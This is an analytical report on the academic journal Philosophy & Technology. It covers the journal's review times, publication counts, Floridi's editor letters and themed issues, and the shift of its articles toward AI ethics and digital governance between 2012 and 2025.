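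The median could be short even if Springer also counted decisions made after review, as long as the editors rejected many papers without review. At one IOP Publishing journal, for example, editors reject 61% of submissions without review. The median time to first decision there is 8 days for papers that do not go to reviewers, 63 days for those that do, and 17 days overall. Invited commentaries could also shorten the median at *Philosophy & Technology*, since the editors sometimes accept them within a day.

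The 9 or 11 days indicate how soon a rejection without review might arrive. For a paper that goes to reviewers, three months is a better guide, though probably not a precise one. Springer has given the same three months each year while the median has changed, which suggests that the figure is a standing estimate.

### Submissions

Neither Springer nor the editors seem to have published the number of submissions or the acceptance rate. The online survey where philosophers report their experiences with journals does not cover this one. Growth in submissions therefore cannot be measured directly.

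Some journals publish their submission and acceptance figures. One of the journals covered by Cambridge University Press' *Journal-level metrics* received 785 original research submissions in 2022, sent 14% of them for review and accepted 6% overall. Its median time to first decision was 9 days, the same as for *Philosophy & Technology* in 2024. The speed of first decisions is very weak evidence of how often they are rejections, so this match does not imply that the two journals have similar acceptance rates.

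Counts of published papers are easier to find, but they vary by source. Scopus counts 309 papers for 2021 to 2024, or about 77 a year. Researcher.Life counts 87 articles in 2023, and РЦНИ counts 131 publications between January 2022 and April 2023, or about 100 a year. Some of the gap may come from editor letters and other short pieces that CiteScore leaves out, but the periods and databases also differ. For the journal's whole history, Exaly lists 519 papers and Researcher.Life lists 737.

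These counts show how much the editors chose to publish. A large expansion or contraction of the journal would show up in them, but a rise in submissions might not, because editors who receive twice as many papers can reject more of them. If the editors accepted half of what they received, 87 articles would mean about 174 submissions. At the Cambridge journal's 6% acceptance rate, 87 articles would mean 1,450 submissions.

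## How the contents moved toward AI and digital governance

In 2012, one of the 27 research articles in *Philosophy & Technology* had AI, algorithms or robots in its title, compared with 36 of 64 in two issues from 2025.

| Year | Issues | Research articles | AI | Data or digital policy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 to 4 | 27 | 1 (4%) | 4 (15%) | 22 (81%) |
| 2018 | 1, 2 and 4 | 21 | 9 (43%) | 4 (19%) | 8 (38%) |
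| 2025 | 2 and 3 | 64 | 36 (56%) | 5 (8%) | 23 (36%) |

These counts are based only on article titles, mostly from contents lists at the Koninklijke Bibliotheek, the national library of the Netherlands. An article counts under AI if its title mentions AI, algorithms, machine learning, robots or another artificial agent such as a chatbot. It counts under data or digital policy if its title instead mentions data, privacy, surveillance, cyber conflict or rules for digital technology. The counts exclude editor letters, commentaries, replies, book symposia, reports and corrections, along with pieces of ten pages or fewer from 2012 and 2018, which are mostly introductions and replies. The 2025 lists have no page numbers, so a few unlabelled commentaries probably remain. The list for issue 3 of 2025 dates from early September that year. Classifying borderline titles differently could change any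 of the shares by a few percentage points.

The 2018 figure for AI is probably too high. Seven of the nine articles come from a single themed issue, and the table omits the year's third issue, which was about cyber deterrence. Including that issue would lower the AI share to about a third and leave the combined share for AI, data and digital policy roughly unchanged.

That combined share rose from 19% to 62% between 2012 and 2018, and then hardly changed, though the balance within it shifted from data to AI. The journal also grew. The two issues from 2025 contain 23 articles on other subjects, one more than the whole of 2012, so the AI papers mostly added to the older kind of work rather than replacing it.

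### What became rarer and what stayed

The second issue of 2012 shows the early mix of subjects. Pablo Schyfter applied Heidegger's concept of "standing reserve", things that people treat as stock waiting to be used, to synthetic biology. Steven Dorrestijn drew on Michel Foucault to explain how technologies shape the people who live with them. Asle Kiran wrote about how design and use depend on each other, and Lawrence Busch and Kyle Powys Whyte replied to an earlier paper on technical standards. Of the five research articles, only the one on internet neutrality dealt with digital policy.

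The other issues that year had narrower themes. The third was about personal identity online, with papers on Facebook profiles of the dead and on the virtual world Second Life. About 40% of the year's articles already concerned digital technology in some way: the eight research articles in that issue and three papers on information warfare, the web of data and internet neutrality. All eight research articles in the fourth issue were about biology or human enhancement, according to the Koninklijke Bibliotheek. One made a case for using drugs or other brain interventions to help couples stay together.

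Biology has since become much rarer. None of the 64 articles from 2025 has genetics or synthetic biology in its title, although the journal published a paper on genetically modified organisms in 2018 and one on artificial wombs in 2024. Medicine now appears mainly in connection with AI, as in a 2025 article on radiologists who read scans together with a machine.

Continental philosophy has lasted better, often by taking AI as its subject. The Koninklijke Bibliotheek lists a 2025 article that applies Jean Baudrillard to the "dead internet theory", the idea that machines now produce most of what appears online. Another connects Jacques Derrida's *différance* with data drift, in which the data a model receives in use stop resembling its training data. Some older debates have continued without involving AI. In 2012, Robert Scharff asked whether philosophers who study particular technologies had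 become too concrete, and in 2025 Tijs Vandemeulebroucke's "Being Blinded by the Concrete" took up a similar complaint.

### Robots, war and big data in the early letters

Floridi wrote about AI in his editor letters well before most of the journal's articles did. His second letter was about energy and appeared in an issue with three papers on nuclear power and radiation. His third was about AI and introduced a collection on robots.

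In the letter *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) separated two aims of AI research. One is to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour by other means, at which he thought engineers had been "astoundingly successful". The other is to produce intelligence itself, and in this he called AI "a dismal disappointment". IBM's Watson had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Floridi thought this showed only that a machine can be smart without being intelligent.

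Floridi argued that unintelligent machines can work in a complicated world because people rebuild it to suit them. In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher works because someone has built a suitable envelope around a simple mechanism, and he said people had been doing the same to offices, roads and cities for decades. In his view, driverless vehicles were improving mainly because their surroundings had become easier for machines to handle. He warned that people may end up adjusting to their devices because nothing else works, and he wanted designers to consider that danger early.

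Floridi then asked whether cyber attacks fit the theory philosophers have developed over centuries about when a war is just and how to fight it justly, or whether they required a new one. For example, it is unclear how anyone would surrender to a cyber enemy, or in what sense a soldier steering a robot from a distance can be brave. He also asked whether a robot pet is better than a goldfish, and why anyone who is comfortable with affection for animals should object to affection for machines. These questions look much closer to the journal's contents in 2025 than in 2012. The 2025 articles include one on love letters written by AI and several on avatars for the dying and the bereaved.

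Floridi's letter on big data opened the 2012 issue on genetics and human enhancement, which shows how far his interests could be from the papers around it. In *Big Data and Their Epistemological Challenge*, Floridi (2012) cited an estimate that humanity had accumulated 180 exabytes of data by 2006 and 1,600 by 2011 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). He connected this to the issue's theme by observing that genetics is one of the sciences that need the most data. An earlier letter that year was on the philosophy of information policies.

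Between 2013 and 2017 the letters covered varied subjects with no common theme. The sdvig press listing includes pieces on information quality, education, group privacy and the politics of uncertainty. A 2017 letter returned to the subject of robots, discussing jobs and taxes.

### Soft ethics and its critics

Floridi's letters turned decisively to digital governance in 2018. *Soft ethics and the governance of the digital* (Floridi, 2018) starts from the claim that people in advanced societies now live online and offline at once. Floridi compares asking which one someone is in to asking whether the water is fresh or salty where a river meets the sea. Digital technology is well suited to this mixed environment and changes very fast there. Floridi thinks the important question is what kind of society people want to design, because the digital revolution is also changing their views about what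 is valuable and how to behave. He considers the speed of change, which makes people nervous, a distraction.

Law settles only part of that question, so he divides ethics in two. Hard ethics concerns what is right and wrong when people make new laws or challenge existing ones. Soft ethics concerns what an organization that already complies with the law ought to do beyond it. In a second letter that year, *Soft ethics*, Floridi (2018) applied the distinction to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. He argued that soft ethics gives organizations a "dual advantage" by helping them find opportunities and manage risks.

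One worry is that companies will use the soft part to avoid the hard part. Wagner made this objection to technology ethics in general in *Ethics as an escape*. He wrote that where governments are unable or unwilling to regulate, ethics becomes the easy option and "the new 'industry self-regulation'". His example was a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, while avoiding any responsibility for its data protection scandal.

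Floridi's definitions partly answer Wagner's criticism. Soft ethics begins after compliance, so a company that breaks data protection law cannot claim to be practising it, and anyone who thinks the law is too weak can still use hard ethics to demand a better one. Wagner admitted that his criticism was unfair to many people who think carefully about ethical frameworks. But he was describing how companies use ethics in politics, and a definition cannot stop them. The "dual advantage" may even make the problem worse, because it is an argument for ethics based on the benefits to organizations.

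*Making sense of data ethics*, a study of European policy debates between 2015 and 2018, raises a different difficulty. It argues that no definition of data ethics in those debates was neutral about values and politics. If so, advising organizations to do more than the law requires does not settle whose values they should follow in doing so. Two companies could both comply with the privacy law, go beyond it in opposite directions and each call the result soft ethics.

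### From European law to ChatGPT

Floridi followed the news closely in his later letters. Another letter from 2018, *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes and a future of ectypes*, discussed how fakes made with AI can undermine trust in what people see and hear. (An ectype is a copy, such as the impression a seal leaves in wax.) Floridi also noted that databases and detection tools make forgeries easier to spot. The 2019 letter on turning the principles of digital ethics into practice described five risks of being unethical. In 2020 he wrote about COVID-19 apps and about digital sovereignty, especially for the EU.

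The letter on the philosophical approach of Europe's AI legislation came out on 3 June 2021, six weeks after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Speed is one advantage of a format without outside review, and a research article on the same proposal could hardly have appeared so soon.

In 2023 Floridi returned to the argument of 2011, and his position had hardly changed even though the technology was very different. The title of his letter on ChatGPT described AI as "Agency Without Intelligence", and Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his work on the subject explains the idea with the same dishwasher example. In a conversation published by Public Seminar in 2025, he still distinguished between solving a puzzle and understanding it.

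Floridi's position is difficult to test because AI's failures seem to confirm that it lacks intelligence, while he can attribute its successes to engineering. He is right that the same result can come from very different processes, as when a person and a machine both wash the dishes. But a critic could fairly ask what evidence, other than performance, would show that a machine was intelligent.

The editor letters have always covered other subjects besides AI. The issue with the ChatGPT letter also had one on climate change. In 2024 Floridi wrote about the persuasive power of AI, the renewed attention to hardware, and why he considered the enthusiasm for AI another technology bubble. In 2025 he proposed a new academic discipline, "content studies", and the Koninklijke Bibliotheek also lists a piece in which he conjectures that AI has to trade certainty against scope. Both are presumably editor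 letters, because the editor-in-chief is not allowed to publish research articles in the journal, although the title of the second sounds very much like that of a research article.

### The themed issues

Guest editors brought much of the early work on AI and governance into the journal.

| Issue | Theme | Guest editors |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, issue 3 | Robots in war and civilian life | John Sullins |
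| 2017, issue 3 | Art and creative machines | David Gunkel |
| 2018, issue 1 | Financial technologies | Mark Coeckelbergh, Quinn DuPont and Wessel Reijers |
| 2018, issue 2 | Countercultures of data | Anna Lauren Hoffmann |
| 2018, issue 3 | Cyber deterrence | Mariarosaria Taddeo |
| 2018, issue 4 | The governance of algorithms | Marcello D'Agostino and Massimo Durante |

The last of these, *The governance of algorithms* (d'Agostino and Durante 2018), had the most lasting effect. It contains what later became the journal's most cited paper, on fair and accountable decisions by algorithms. Other contributors asked whether making an algorithm transparent is enough to restore accountability, and how Facebook should use AI to prevent suicides.

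In the collection on financial technologies, for example, Reijers and Coeckelbergh (2018) applied an older philosopher's work to a new technology. They took from Paul Ricoeur the idea that a story works by organizing characters and events into a plot, and argued that a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that is very hard to alter, does something similar. It makes the plot of a financial transaction more rigid and replaces dealings between people with automatic code. They therefore wanted the public to have more say in how blockchains are used. This seems sensible, but the comparison with stories describes the rigidity better than it shows when rigidity is harmful, since a rule that nobody can bend prevents favouritism as well as mercy.

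### What the recent AI articles are about

Judging by their titles, 24 of the 36 AI articles from 2025 are about ethics, law or politics. Their topics include whether patients can consent to treatment based on an AI system nobody can explain, whether robots deserve moral consideration and whether a global ban on killer robots is necessary. Most of the rest are about trust, knowledge, explanation or language.

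Digital governance is a much smaller part of this than Floridi's letters suggest. Only seven of the 64 titles mention law, rights, regulation, governance, bans or political legitimacy. One is Michele Loi's article on the "systemic risks" that the EU's Digital Services Act leaves undefined. In 2018 the figure was three of 21, so by this rough measure governance's share of the journal has not grown since.

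Some authors write as philosophers about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values and intentions. One 2025 article, whose title includes the question "Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?", concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. None of the 36 titles mentions a new training method or a safety test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* likewise treats technical safety as a separate perspective on AI. It also describes policy debates as "largely divorced from philosophy", which makes articles like Loi's more unusual.

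Authorship has become a separate topic in the journal since ChatGPT. According to Mollema, in *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*, Tiegue Vieira Rodrigues argued in the journal in 2026 that a person who writes with AI is an author in the way a good curator is. Rodrigues borrowed a test from the theory of knowledge, in which an archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. By this test, a text written with AI would belong to the person whose skill in questioning, judging, combining and arranging the material made it good.

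This gives a plausible answer to who is responsible for what such a text says. By this test, a student who hands in a correct essay straight from a chatbot would presumably not be its author, because the essay's accuracy does not come from the student's skill. Editors and teachers would have trouble applying the test, since they usually see only the finished text.

### Why the contents changed

Floridi is the most obvious explanation for the shift, since he has run the journal throughout and was writing there about robots and big data in 2011 and 2012. But the articles did not simply follow his letters. He wrote most about digital governance after 2018, while the growth in articles was in the ethics of AI. He also did not need to rewrite the journal's aims. *Call for Papers for Philosophy and Technology’s special issue on Financial Technologies* (2016) still used the wording of the 2010 scope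 statement.

The editors had more influence through the themed issues, at least for a time. They gave all four issues of 2018 a digital theme, and one of them supplied most of that year's AI articles. The call for papers on financial technologies went out about two years before the issue appeared, so the contents of 2018 partly reflect choices made in 2016. The 2025 articles cover such varied subjects that one or two collections are unlikely to account for them.

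Authors may have sent in more papers on AI. This is likely, given how many philosophers now write about it, but without submission figures nobody outside the journal can tell how much of the rise is due to submissions and how much to the editors' preferences. Invited commentaries make AI even more visible to readers. Five of the 25 items in the Koninklijke Bibliotheek list for the last issue of 2024 belong to discussions of fair algorithms. The table excludes labelled commentaries, so they do not explain the rise it shows.

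The whole field seems to have moved in the same direction, judging by neighbouring journals. *Ethics and Information Technology*, also published by Springer, carried 31 items in its first two issues of 2025. In a sample of twelve of these from the lists of the Koninklijke Bibliotheek, five have AI, algorithms or robots in their titles, and another is about "responsibility gaps", a common topic in AI ethics. The sample is too small for comparing percentages. *Ethics and Information Technology* also covered information technology from the start, so its subject matter had less need to change.

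Debates now pass between *Philosophy & Technology* and *Ethics and Information Technology*. In 2024, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater published "ChatGPT is bullshit" in the latter, using "bullshit" in the philosophical sense of speech indifferent to truth. Jimmy Alfonso Licon responded in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2025 that ChatGPT is bullshit partly because people are bullshitters. Hicks, Humphries and Slater replied in the same journal in 2026 with "LLMs bullshit by design". The journal's habit of printing replies allowed the argument to continue there without Floridi having to plan it.
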